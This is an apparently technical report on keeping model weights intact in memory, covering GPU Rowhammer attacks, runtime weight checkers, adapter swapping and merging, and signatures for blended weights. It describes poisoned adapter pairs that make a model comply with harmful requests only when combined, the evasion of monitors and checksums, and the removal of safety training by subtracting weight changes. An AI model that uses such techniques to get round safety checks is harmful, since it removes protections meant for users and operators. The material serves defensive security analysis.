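The same research group later found a way to cause far more flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, presented at the computer-security conference CCS in November 2026, tested four NVIDIA workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. With ECC off, they found 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. They then counted how often several flips fell within the same 16 bytes, which they believe is the block size of NVIDIA's code:

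| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips in four banks | Triple flips in four banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

ECC was off during these tests, so the 387 double flips and 2 triple flips are errors it would have had to handle rather than errors it failed to correct.

The A6000 was the only card on which Lin and colleagues could test the attack with ECC enabled, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them change the setting. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, or about one an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until somebody reset the card. A reset in the cloud takes about 20 minutes, so an attacker could keep the card out of use for about five and a half hours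 a day.

They also caused one triple-bit flip that ECC treated as a single-bit error. As in the small code above, the card reported a repair, changed a fourth bit and continued with wrong data.

Even a detected error left a check-to-use gap, because programs already running on the GPU could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them. Lin and colleagues used both detected and silent errors to gain administrator privileges on the host computer from an ordinary program. The attack through detected errors worked only on machines that did not use an IOMMU to restrict the GPU's access to main memory, but the attack through the silent error worked even with the IOMMU on.

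These attacks targeted the tables that control access to memory, not the weights. A silent error could also hit a weight, but with one such error in four banks, an attacker would need a lot of luck to hit a damaging bit of a particular model. Taking over the host is the more serious danger to weights, because an attacker with administrator access can overwrite any weight directly and replace the program that is supposed to check them.

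Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A10, L4, L40, A30, RTX 4090 or RTX 3080 Mobile, or on newer workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ada generation. These cards use GDDR6, GDDR6X or HBM2 memory, so the type of memory alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable. The tests covered one gigabyte on each card and used patterns developed for older cards, so they do not rule out other attacks.

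The tests did not include the H100 or later server cards. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. This error correction hides single bit flips, but enough flips in one block can defeat it too.

NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026). OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for researchers, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now together with the IOMMU, and advises customers who need more assurance to use its data-centre products. It also recommends monitoring error counts and unexpected resets, and reviewing which users share a GPU. A driver update alone does not fully solve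 the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware.

Monitoring error counts can reveal an attack early, because an attacker usually causes many repairable errors before causing an unrepairable one. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops counting after a few thousand errors. As lasting solutions, they suggest stronger error-correcting codes and memory chips that count how often a program activates each row, which require new hardware.

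### Checking weights while the model computes

Some researchers have tried to detect changed weights whatever the cause. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) describes the main early designs. RADAR (2021) divides each layer's weights into groups and stores a two-bit checksum for each group. HASHTAG (2021) stores hashes only for the layers most vulnerable to bit flips. Both compute these values before deployment and check them again while the model runs. The assumed attacker is usually another user of the same machine, who can flip bits but has no special privileges.

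A two-bit checksum adds only 0.05% to the storage for a group of 512 eight-bit weights (2 bits on top of 4,096). But it has only four possible values, so a change that scrambled it at random would go undetected one time in four. It can work well for detecting a few damaging flips, but it offers far less assurance than a hash. Other run-time checkers from those years slowed models down noticeably, by 9.1% and 9.7% in two cases, according to Yan and colleagues.

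A flipped bit in the program that runs the model can also do harm, and no check on the weights will detect it. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematical library, one at a time, while it ran an image-recognition network. Only 85 changes reduced the network's accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or delays. Random bit flips would rarely hit one of these jumps, but an attacker who has studied the library could find them. The library's code therefore needs its own check in memory.

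Two designs from 2026 build the check into the chip. The first is SANAI, described by Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, which hides check bits inside the weights:

1. Before deployment, a program flips bits in each layer in turn and measures the loss of accuracy, which shows which layers are fragile.
2. It computes check bits for the most significant bits of the weights in the fragile layers.
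3. It writes these check bits into the lowest bits of weights in sturdier layers, where a small change hardly affects the model. A secret key determines how it hides them and which weights it groups together.
4. When the model runs, the key recovers the check bits, and the decoder repairs flipped bits in the fragile layers.

The protected model takes up no more memory than the original, but its bits differ, so either the publisher would have to add the check bits before signing the model or the operator would have to approve a new hash.

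In one test, an attack that flipped 160 bits in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 70% to 37%. SANAI restored the score to 70%. SANAI can protect at most about 48% of a model before it runs out of room in the sturdier layers, so the result depends on choosing the right layers to protect. When it protected only 10% of an image network, the decoder repaired every error in the protected part, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the attack had also damaged the rest. The tests on language models left out the large tables that turn words into numbers and back.

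The hardware version of SANAI is simpler. It reads the weights in blocks of 16, checks each block on its way to the arithmetic units, and raises a flag if it finds an error, leaving the repair to software. Its error-detecting code catches any combination of up to four bit flips in a block. Someone who knew the code could in principle choose five or more flips that cancel out and escape detection, and the key would not prevent this because it only masks the check bits. In practice, flipping exactly those bits in the same block would be very hard.

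*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) checks each layer's output instead of the weights. It adds counters to the chip that measure statistics of the output, such as how many values are zero and how widely they spread. A small classifier, trained in advance on clean and damaged models, then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal.

| | SANAI, hardware version | BARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
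| What it stores | Check bits inside the weights, and a secret key | A profile of each layer's normal output, and the classifier |
| When it checks | Whenever the chip reads a block of weights | As each layer computes |
| Detection | Every single-bit flip | Up to 98% accuracy on image models, 74% to 95% on language models |
| Overhead | 0.41% more chip area, 0.63% more power, no delay | Under 4% more area, under 3% more energy, about 6% to 10% more delay |
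| Attacker | Flips chosen bits, but cannot reach the checker or its key | Flips chosen bits, but cannot reach the counters or the classifier |

BARE-AI is not accurate enough on language models to be the only safeguard. If a classifier with 95% accuracy makes its mistakes equally often on clean and damaged models, it will raise 50 false alarms in every 1,000 checks of a clean model. BARE-AI's repair method replaces suspicious weights with values typical of their layer. This nearly restored the accuracy of image models and partly restored that of language models, but the repaired weights differ from the publisher's, so their hash will not match. Reloading the signed weights after an alarm is safer than relying on this repair.

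Both designs need new chips and so far exist only as simulations and circuit designs. Operators of current GPUs have to rely on ECC and on software that periodically rehashes the weights.

### How often to check

Suppose software hashes all the weights every T seconds, and each pass takes h seconds. A bit that flips at a random moment goes undetected for T/2 seconds on average and about T seconds at worst. If the GPU can't do other work during the pass, the check uses a fraction h/T of the GPU's time.

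At 89 gigabytes per second, the GPU hashing rate derived earlier from the measurements by Gan and Ghodsi, a 100-gigabyte model takes about 1.1 seconds. For a service that answers eight requests a second, this gives:

| Interval between checks | Share of GPU time | Average exposure | Requests answered with the wrong weight, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 11% | 5 seconds | 40 |
| 1 minute | 1.9% | 30 seconds | 240 |
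| 10 minutes | 0.19% | 5 minutes | 2,400 |

Halving the exposure doubles the amount of checking. Checking one block of a hash tree at a time avoids long pauses but leaves the average exposure the same. It also lets the operator check fragile layers more often than others. A service that must not give any wrong answers could also hold back each answer until the next check has passed, which would delay answers by up to T seconds.

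When a check fails, the server has to reload the weights from a clean copy. It must also discard everything in the KV cache computed since the last successful check, just as it must discard the affected part of the cache after a revocation.

Checking the weights at regular intervals works against random bit flips and against Rowhammer, which can't easily flip a bit back on demand. It works less well against an attacker who controls the server, who could restore the correct weights just before each check and remove them again afterwards. Checking at random times makes this harder, but a checker running on a server the attacker controls is unreliable anyway.

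### What swapping adds

A checker for a fixed model needs one set of reference values, but if the server swaps adapters, the checker needs a set for each adapter. These sets take up little storage. With the 8,192-byte blocks that Gan and Ghodsi used and 32-byte hashes, a 35-megabyte adapter has about 4,270 block hashes, which take up 137 kilobytes. The hashes for 2,000 adapters take up about 270 megabytes. Only the roots of the hash trees need specially protected storage, and 2,000 roots fit in 64 kilobytes.

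Timing is more difficult. When the server replaces adapter A with adapter B, it must also replace the checker's reference values. Whichever it replaces first, a check that runs before it replaces the other will raise a false alarm. Pausing the checker during each swap avoids false alarms but leaves the weights unchecked during the pause, and an attacker who can trigger swaps can cause these pauses as often as they like.

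The server can avoid the problem by never overwriting an adapter in use:

1. It copies adapter B to free pages of GPU memory.
2. It hashes B there and compares the result with the approved list.
3. It changes a single entry in a table, which contains both B's location and its reference values. The model and the checker both use this entry.
4. It frees A's pages once no request is using them.

The table then needs as much protection as the weights, since an attacker who changes an entry can direct both the model and the checker to other pages. In a system such as S-LoRA, where adapters and the KV cache share one pool of pages, the checker must also use the table to tell which pages currently hold weights, because KV cache pages have no fixed reference value.

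Merging makes errors harder to detect because the server has to compute a new reference value after each merge. If a bit flips during the merge, the server will compute that value from corrupted weights, and later checks will not detect the error.

Both new designs would also need work for every adapter. SANAI's program would have to find the fragile layers and hide check bits in each one. Its tests used integer weights, whereas many adapters use floating-point numbers. Because an adapter is meant to change the output of the layers it is attached to, BARE-AI might flag a legitimate swap as an attack unless it had a separate profile for each adapter.

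### Protected execution on CPUs and GPUs

All of these checks need a place for their reference values that the attacker can't reach. Protected execution can provide one, either in an enclave, as with Intel's SGX, or in an isolated virtual machine, as with Intel's TDX. How far it also keeps the weights unchanged differs from one product to another:

| | First version of Intel SGX | Intel TDX | NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode |
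|---|---|---|---|
| What the hardware encrypts | The enclave's memory | The virtual machine's main memory | Traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory |
| Integrity check on memory | Tree of counters | Optional short code for each small block | Codes on the traffic, ECC in GPU memory |
| Whether someone with physical access can put old values back | No | Yes | Not in the traffic; GPU memory has no check for it |
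| What attestation covers | The program, as it loads | The virtual machine's initial contents, plus entries that its software adds later | The GPU's firmware and settings, when a session starts |

Encryption alone does not keep weights intact. TDX encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each of which holds eight 16-bit weights. If one encrypted bit flips and ECC does not repair it, the whole block decrypts to random data. Each of the eight weights then has an even chance of having a 1 as its highest exponent bit, so the probability that none does is 1 in 256. With encryption, an attacker can no longer choose a weight's new value, but a single flip is more likely to wreck the model.

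Replay also remains possible. An attacker with access to the memory modules could overwrite an adapter with an older encrypted version and restore that version's integrity code, so TDX's optional integrity check would still pass.

On the H100, the weights are unencrypted once they reach GPU memory. The GPU blocks access to them from outside the protected session, and its memory is in the same package as the processor, where it is hard to attach a device. Confidential mode also helps against Rowhammer because it assigns the whole GPU to a single customer. Lin and colleagues point out in GPUHammer that this keeps an attacker's data out of the memory banks that hold the victim's. NVIDIA's other method of safely sharing a server GPU gives each user separate memory channels, which has the same effect. Neither method protects customers from untrusted programs they run on the GPU themselves.

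Attestation for the H100 does not cover the weights, so software in the protected virtual machine must hash them itself, as Li, Ma and Yan did for their private adapter. With TDX, the software can also add each adapter's hash to a register like those used in measured boot, so that a remote customer can check which adapters the server has loaded. This check cannot detect a bit that flips in GPU memory afterwards, because the recorded hash stays the same.

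The physical attacks published in 2025 weaken these guarantees further. Battering RAM makes replay practical on main memory. TEE.fail targets the keys used for attestation, and an attacker who obtains them can produce a valid attestation for an unprotected machine. A customer might then send private weights to what appears to be a protected server with an H100, where the operator can read and change them without attacking the GPU's memory.

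Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of what their products protect against.

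## Why blended weights escape exact checks

The checks described so far, whether they run at loading or in memory, compare weights with a reference made in advance. Under soft selection, the network computes with a weighted average of the stored programs, and that average usually has no reference.

### Hashes of the parts do not add up

A checker could do without a stored reference for a mixture if it could compute the mixture's hash from the hashes of its parts. This works for the toy hash from the hash-tree example, the last two digits of 7n + 1. The hashes of 12 and 8 are 85 and 57, and the hash of their average, 10, is 71, which is the average of 85 and 57. But this regularity also makes the toy hash easy to forge, so designers of real hash functions remove such patterns. As a result, the hashes of two programs don't help a checker compute the hash of their average. Because a signature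 covers a hash, signatures on two programs don't provide a signature for their mixture either.

Large language models now run on blended weights too. *AdaFuse* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Baidu in which a small network called a router picks two adapters for each token and gives each a share. It usually picks from a set of 4 to 16. The server adds the weighted sum of the two adapters to the base weights in GPU memory, then computes the token with the result. *CoMoL* (2026) also merges the adapters it selects for each token, and *qa-FLoRA* (Shukla, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) sets the shares separately for each query.

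Even with a reference, hashing the merged weights for every token would take too long. Llama2-7B has 6.74 billion weights, which take up about 13.5 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. At the GPU hashing rate of 89 gigabytes per second used earlier, hashing them once takes about 150 milliseconds. Li, Kong and colleagues measured 2.4 milliseconds per token for the same model without adapters.

### Checking the ingredients instead

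The best reply is that a mixture does not need a hash of its own. If the stored programs and the blending code are intact and the shares are known, only one result is possible, leaving rounding aside for the moment. A checker could take these steps:

1. Compare the hashes of all stored programs and keys with a signed list.
2. Verify the blending code and the weights of the network that produces the query.
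3. Record the shares at each step, or the inputs needed to recompute them.
4. Recompute the mixture for a sample of steps and compare it with the working weights in memory.

This secures correct derivation, meaning the working weights came from the approved programs by the approved rule. If an attacker overwrote the working weights directly, the comparison in step 4 would detect it whenever the sample included that step.

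A signature on a stored program may mean that somebody tested the program before approving it. When a system blends weights in response to a request, nobody has tested the resulting mixture, because it did not exist until the request arrived. The same is true of the machine code that a just-in-time compiler produces.

When one training procedure produces the store, the query network and the blending rule, as in the Neural Stored-program Memory, the maker can treat them as one large network with fixed weights. Testing and signing that network arguably gives as much assurance as testing and signing any other. This argument is weaker for a server that combines adapters from different makers, because each maker tested one adapter in isolation, and every addition to the store creates a new combined network that somebody would have to test again.

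### Two programs that output nothing

A very small network is enough to prove that tests of the stored programs do not carry over to their mixtures. It has two weights, a and b, and computes

output = b · max(0, a · x)

The function max(0, …) leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. Many real networks use it between layers.

Program P has the weights (1, 0), so it multiplies by 0 at the end and outputs 0 for every x. Program Q has the weights (0, 1), so it multiplies x by 0 at the start and also outputs 0 for every x. Every test of either program will therefore give 0. But an equal blend of the two has the weights (0.5, 0.5), and at x = 1 it outputs 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

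If P's share is s, the blend has the weights (s, 1 − s) and outputs s(1 − s)x for any positive x:

| Share of P | Weights (a, b) | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0.982 | (0.982, 0.018) | 0.018 |
| 0.690 | (0.690, 0.310) | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |

In the earlier example, strengths of 5 and 1 produced the shares 0.982 and 0.690. Each program has a different half of the calculation, and the blend connects the two halves.

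A single linear layer behaves better. It multiplies its input c by a weight matrix and does nothing else, so

c(s₁W₁ + s₂W₂) = s₁(cW₁) + s₂(cW₂)

Blending the weights is then the same as blending the outputs, and every number in the result lies between those the two programs would have produced. The interface network that Le and colleagues load from their program store is a layer of this kind, but its output is a set of commands for the data memory, and the memory operations that follow are not linear.

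Suppose the data memory has three slots with the contents (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the controller reads the slot whose contents are closest in direction to its command. One program issues the command (1, 0) and reads the first slot. The other issues (0, 1) and reads the second. An equal blend of the two programs issues (0.5, 0.5), which has the same direction as (1, 1), so the controller reads the third slot, which neither program reads. The real network also blends the slots when it reads, so the third slot would only get the largest share.

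*Neurocoder* loses the proportional behaviour within a single layer because it blends columns and rows separately before multiplying them. The product then includes columns from one program multiplied by rows from another, much as the small network combines a from P with b from Q.

### Adapters that are harmful only together

Several experiments from 2026 produced the same effect in full-size models. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes a mathematics adapter and a writing-style adapter trained to appear harmless separately but make a model comply with harmful requests when loaded together. With either adapter alone, the language model Qwen2.5-7B gave no harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests. With both loaded, it complied with 91% or 100% of the requests, depending on which automatic judge rated the answers. It complied less often with a harder set of requests not used in training.

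*LoRango* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. The altered adapters redirected 2.8% to 4.6% of images to content the user had not asked for when loaded separately, and about 98% when loaded as a matching pair. The server adds both adapters to the base weights as usual, and the model's own nonlinear steps then produce the redirection. Mismatched pairs had an effect in only 0.5% of cases, so testing each new adapter with a few popular ones would probably not reveal the problem.

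The evidence for complete models is less clear. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered pairs of language models and averaged their weights. The merged models gave harmful answers to 72% to 85% of harmful requests, compared with 2% to 24% for merges of the unaltered models. The paper describes the altered models as safe on their own, but one altered Llama 2 model already answered 26% of the requests harmfully, up from 3% before it was altered, so a careful test of that model alone should have raised suspicion.

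In all three cases, somebody designed the parts to fail when combined. Much less is known about accidental failures. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that their parts did not, and that testing every possible input is not feasible. By contrast, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended instruction-trained models with their untrained base versions in proportions from 0.1 to 0.9, and scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for one model. Safety scores on toxic language fell towards the base model's level as its share grew.

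The same paper concludes that such a blend is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Its measurements on two models are consistent with this, but "inherently" is too strong. P and Q both output 0 but their blend does not, so a blend can be worse than either model it came from.

### Inputs that choose the weights

An attacker needs write access to memory to change stored weights. Under soft selection, however, the working weights also depend on the query and its strength, which the controller computes from its input. Whoever supplies the input therefore has some influence over the working weights without changing a single stored bit. If an input lowers the strength from 5 to 1, the small network's output at x = 1 rises about twelvefold, from 0.018 to 0.214. An input that turns the query towards a different key can have a similar effect.

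The closest equivalent in ordinary code is a jump whose destination the program computes as it runs. Control-flow integrity restricts such a jump to a list of permitted destinations, which analysis can produce because the number of destinations is limited. Shares vary continuously, and the network was built to produce all of them, so there is no natural list of forbidden ones. An operator could still reject, for example, any mixture whose largest share is below 0.95. This would keep the small network's output at x = 1 below 0.05, but would also block mixtures that a real network needs for normal work.

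Every network's behaviour depends on its input, and attackers already search for inputs that make ordinary models misbehave. Letting the input select adapters matters more if the store contains adapters that are harmful only together. In the experiments with colluding adapters, a user had to load both. A router that picks two adapters for each token could combine them without any user's decision, and an attacker would only need to find text that makes the router pick them. In AdaFuse, the router decides once, at the first layer, and the choice applies to all layers. The collusion experiments did not involve a router, so how easily this attack would work is unknown.

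The shares also matter after an incident, because an operator who has logged only the names of the stored adapters cannot reconstruct the weights that produced a particular answer. Two adapter numbers and two shares take only a few bytes per token, so there is little reason not to log them.

### Merging and rounding

Merging an adapter and removing it again can leave a rounding error in the base weights, as noted earlier. How often this happens depends on the number format. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only seven fraction bits. Neighbouring values are 0.0078125 apart just above 1 and 0.00390625 apart just below it. Suppose a base weight is 1.0 and an adapter adds 0.003:

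1. Merging the adapter gives 1.003. The nearest value in bfloat16 is 1.0, so the weight does not change.
2. Removing the adapter gives 0.997. The nearest value is 0.99609375, so this is what the server stores.

The base weight is now wrong by about 0.004. Most weights return to their exact starting value because the spacing is the same before and after the addition. Errors arise where the spacing changes, as it does at 1. But a model has billions of weights, and one wrong weight changes the hash even though nobody has attacked the system.

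The errors can also build up. If the server then merges and removes another adapter that adds 0.006, the weight goes from 0.99609375 to 1.0 and then to 0.9921875. This matters for systems like *dLoRA* (2024), which merges and unmerges adapters repeatedly while it serves requests.

AdaFuse switches adapters at every token. To save time, it subtracts the previous token's adapters and adds the new ones in a single operation on the weights in memory. If those weights are in bfloat16, the result can depend on earlier switches. Suppose the previous adapters added 0.003 to a weight of 1.0, which rounded to 1.0, and the new ones add 0.006. The switch adds only the difference, 0.003, and the weight again rounds to 1.0. Starting from a clean copy, the server would have computed 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078125. The stored programs and the current shares therefore no longer determine the working weights.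 A checker would have to repeat every earlier switch in order, unless the server regularly started again from a clean copy.

Even a single blend can have more than one result, because the order of addition matters. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to 1.0 twice gives 1.0, but adding the two small numbers first and then adding 1.0 gives 1.0078125. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads, and some routines combine the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. A deterministic kernel, a GPU routine that always adds in the same order, avoids this but is sometimes slower. It allows exact comparison only if the checker uses the same order and rounding, and a different GPU model or a new library version may change both.

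Another solution is to accept small differences. A tolerance check recomputes the blend and passes it if every weight is within, say, 0.004 of the expected value. That is just enough to allow the rounding error of 0.00390625 in the first example. But the adapter added only 0.003, so the check would also pass if the adapter were missing.

Small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in a layer's output. Suppose each output is the sum of 4,096 inputs multiplied by weights of about 0.02 in size. If the inputs are all 1 or −1 and the signs are random, a typical output is about 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.3. An attacker who changes every weight by only 0.001, always in the direction that increases the output for one chosen input, adds 0.001 × 4,096, or 4.1, to that output. Genuine rounding errors push the output in different directions and mostly cancel out. A checker that also limits the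 combined effect of the differences leaves an attacker less room than one that only checks each weight separately, but it still leaves some.

### Using one program at a time

Hard selection removes the need for a tolerance, because the working weights are an exact copy of a stored program with a signed hash.

Selecting a single program makes training harder, because training needs the gradual changes that soft selection provides. A common workaround is to run the network with one program but calculate the training adjustments as if it had used a mixture, which makes the adjustments only approximate. The Gumbel-softmax function, which Le and colleagues used in one experiment, adds random noise to the scores so that the network selects different programs. The noise makes training less stable, and a program that the network rarely selects gets little training.

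An operator could also train with soft selection and switch to hard selection afterwards. In the earlier example, the switch would barely change the working weights at a strength of 5, but would change them a great deal at a strength of 1. Le and colleagues' network sometimes relied on a mixture. When it repeated a sequence several times, one program did most of the reading, but another contributed when the network had to return to the beginning. Forcing a single choice then might disrupt the return.

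Hard selection must also use the same program for every layer. If the small network picks its weights layer by layer, it can take a = 1 from P and b = 1 from Q. Each weight is an exact copy from a signed program, but at x = 1 the output is 1, four times that of the equal blend. A model with 32 layers and eight programs to choose from in each layer has 8³², or about 8 × 10²⁸, such combinations.

### Approving blends in advance

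If a system needs mixtures, its operator can limit it to a fixed set, test each one, and save each approved blend as an ordinary file with its own hash and signature. For example, two rank-16 adapters, each scaled by its share of the blend, fit into a single rank-32 adapter. According to Kliukovkin, DyMerge-LoRA's developers combined adapters this way to compare their system's speed with vLLM's.

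The number of possible blends grows quickly. Two programs with shares in steps of 10% give 11 blends to test, while ten programs with steps of 1% give about 4.3 trillion. *Colluding LoRA* makes a similar point about public collections. A collection of 10,000 adapters contains about 50 million pairs, not counting larger groups or different strengths.

Actual use is much more concentrated. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, analysed 68,195 records from an image-generation service run by Alibaba. About 22% of the records used an adapter, and 1.6% used several, with a maximum of six. The service had 874 adapters, which could form 381,501 pairs. Among the adapters that appeared at least ten times, only 68 pairs occurred together three times or more. In 86% of the records with several adapters, every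 pair was one of these 68.

A short list of tested pairs could therefore cover most requests on such a service, and the server could refuse the rest or send them for review. But each adapter in these records has its own scale factor, so the list would have to fix the scales too. Tests of pairs are also weak evidence about how a group of six adapters would behave. And the list would work poorly with a router, because a router may produce new shares for every token.

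### Bounds that hold for every blend

Sometimes one can prove that a whole region of weights is acceptable instead of testing blends one by one. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start from a trained model and a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on a task. They look for the largest region around the model's weights in which every point meets the requirement. Finding the exact region is too hard, so they restrict the search to simple shapes, such as a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit.

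They designed the method for updates, where it moves any new set of weights that falls outside the region to the nearest point inside it. It also suits blending, because any weighted average of points in a box is also in the box. A publisher who keeps all the stored programs inside the box therefore knows in advance that every mixture will be inside it too, whatever shares the input sets.

A proof that covers a whole box of weights can fail even when every blend is acceptable. The smallest box that contains both P and Q allows a and b to take any values from 0 to 1. At its worst point, (1, 1), the output at x = 1 is 1, although no blend of P and Q gives an output above 0.25. If the requirement were an output of at most 0.5, the proof would fail. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also use zonotopes, which can be slanted and so follow the line between two programs more closely.

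Adapters need an extra precaution because servers often add them instead of averaging them. If a weight may move by at most 1, two adapters that each move it by 0.6 in the same direction are within the limit separately, but together they move it by 1.2. To let a server apply up to two adapters at full strength, each would have to stay within half the limit, which leaves less room to learn anything useful.

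The guarantee also covers only the stated requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues check that requirement on a finite sample of data and calculate the chance that the sample gives a wrong result. Their experiments used accuracy as the requirement for image recognition, hate speech detection and adaptation to other languages. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies a similar box to programs that learn by trial and error, and guarantees safe actions in a given set of situations. For a language model, a rule such as "never help with a dangerous request" is much harder to express as a measurable requirement, and no sample covers every way of phrasing a request.

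### Signatures that survive addition

Cryptographers have developed signatures that remain valid when somebody combines the signed data. *Signing a Linear Subspace* (Boneh, Freeman and colleagues, 2009) presents such signatures for networks whose routers mix packets to improve throughput. Ordinary signatures fail for both mixed packets and blended weights because the combined data is not the data that was signed.

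A simple hash illustrates the principle. Let the hash of a number n be the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by 23. The hash of 3 is 8, and the hash of 5 is 9. Their product, 72, leaves a remainder of 3, which is also the hash of 3 + 5 = 8. So multiplying the hashes gives the hash of the sum. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the rule still works, but finding a different input with the same hash becomes practically impossible. In the signature scheme, anyone can produce a valid signature on the weighted sum without the private key by raising each signature to the power of its coefficient and multiplying the results. *Secure Cloud Storage Protocols with Data Dynamics Using Secure Network Coding Techniques* (2016) uses the same scheme for files in cloud storage.

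The scheme's arithmetic does not match that of soft selection. It works in a finite field, where all results are whole numbers and counting returns to 0 at a fixed limit. In the example, the hashes repeat after 11 steps, so the limit is 11. Half of 7 is then 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 and 18 − 11 = 7. The average of 3 and 4 would therefore be 9 instead of 3.5.

A publisher can avoid fractions by expressing weights in hundredths and shares in thousandths. The first working weight at a strength of 5 is then 982 × 100 + 18 × (−20) = 97,840, which stands for 0.9784. The limit in a real scheme is high enough for such numbers. But the GPU computes with a rounded floating-point version of this weight, which the signature does not cover, so the check again needs a tolerance. The verifier also has to put every weight through cryptographic arithmetic, which is far too slow for billions of weights at every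 token. If the verifier already has the stored programs, recomputing the blend is simpler.

A more basic limit is that the scheme accepts every combination of the signed vectors, including those with huge or negative coefficients. Every possible pair of weights is a combination of P and Q, so signing these two programs excludes nothing. The weights (50, 50) would pass and give an output of 2,500 at x = 1. A real program has far more weights than the store has programs, so an attacker could not insert arbitrary weights, but could still subtract a program instead of adding it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* points out that subtracting the change made by safety training can recover a model without that training.

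Later schemes cover more kinds of calculation. *Linearly Homomorphic Ring Signature Scheme over Lattices* (2025) uses lattices, the basis of some post-quantum cryptography, to continue the work on sums, and cites schemes for polynomials and more general functions. Like the earlier schemes, these would certify how the weights were computed, not whether they are safe to use.

Boneh and colleagues' design makes the coefficients visible. The sender adds extra entries to each vector before signing it, so that P becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) and Q becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). The last two entries of any combination are then its coefficients. A verifier can reject negative coefficients, or coefficients that do not add up to 1, but the equal blend of P and Q would still pass.

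## When the system changes its own weights

A program store does not change while the network runs, so a checker can compare each stored program with a signed original, though it cannot do this for a mixture of programs. Other designs write new weights as part of the computation. After the first write, the weights in memory differ by design from the published ones, and nobody has signed the new weights.

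### Fast weights

Fast weights change with each input. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe the usual arrangement as two networks. One, the programmer, has ordinary weights that stay fixed after training. At each step it changes the other network's weights, which act as a short-term memory. Networks that learn to make such changes date from 1991, according to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021).

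The basic update adds the product of a column and a row to the weight matrix W:

W ← W + η · v · kᵀ

The row kᵀ is a key, the column v is the value to store under that key, and η (the learning rate) sets the strength of the write. To read from the memory, the network multiplies W by a query. Suppose η is 1, W starts as all zeros, and the network makes two writes:

| Key k | Value v | Rows of W afterwards | Result for the query (1, 0) |
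|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 0) and (3, 0) | (2, 3) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 1) and (3, 4) | (2, 3) |

The two keys are at right angles, so the second write does not disturb the first. Now suppose the network wants to store (7, 5) under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both. W already returns (2, 5) for this key, and the basic update would add the new value on top. *Images as Weight Matrices* (2022) uses the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the new value and the old result:

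W ← W + η · (v − Wk) · kᵀ

The difference is (5, 0), so the update adds the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), and the rows of W become (5, 5) and (3, 4). W now returns the correct value, (7, 5), for the new key, but for the query (1, 0) it returns (5, 3) instead of (2, 3). Unlike a write to address 11 in a conventional memory, which leaves address 10 unchanged, a write to a weight matrix under one key can change the result for any key that overlaps with it. A matrix with 4,096 columns can have at most 4,096 keys at right angles to one another.

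The self-referential network that Irie and colleagues built has a single matrix that produces the keys, values and learning rates for changes to itself. When a separate network programs the changes, a hash can at least cover that network, but a fixed hash can't cover the programmer in the self-referential design because each change also alters the part that computes the next one.

### Training at test time

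In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights to the text it is processing. *Titans* (2025) adds a memory module that stores information by changing its own weights during use, and the size of each change depends on how surprising the input is. The paper reports that this works for texts of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the original came without code and left several design choices open, which made its results hard to reproduce.

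Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, apply the idea to existing language models. They make one matrix writable in each of several layers and split the text into chunks, usually of 512 or 1,024 tokens:

1. The model processes a chunk with the current matrix.
2. It computes one key and one value for each token in the chunk. The values contain information about the tokens that follow.
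3. It adds all the products of values and keys to the matrix, then moves on to the next chunk.
4. At the end of the document, it restores the original matrix.

On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, this raised the score of a model with 4 billion weights from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens. The comparison model had the same additional training. At 4,000 tokens, the score fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%.

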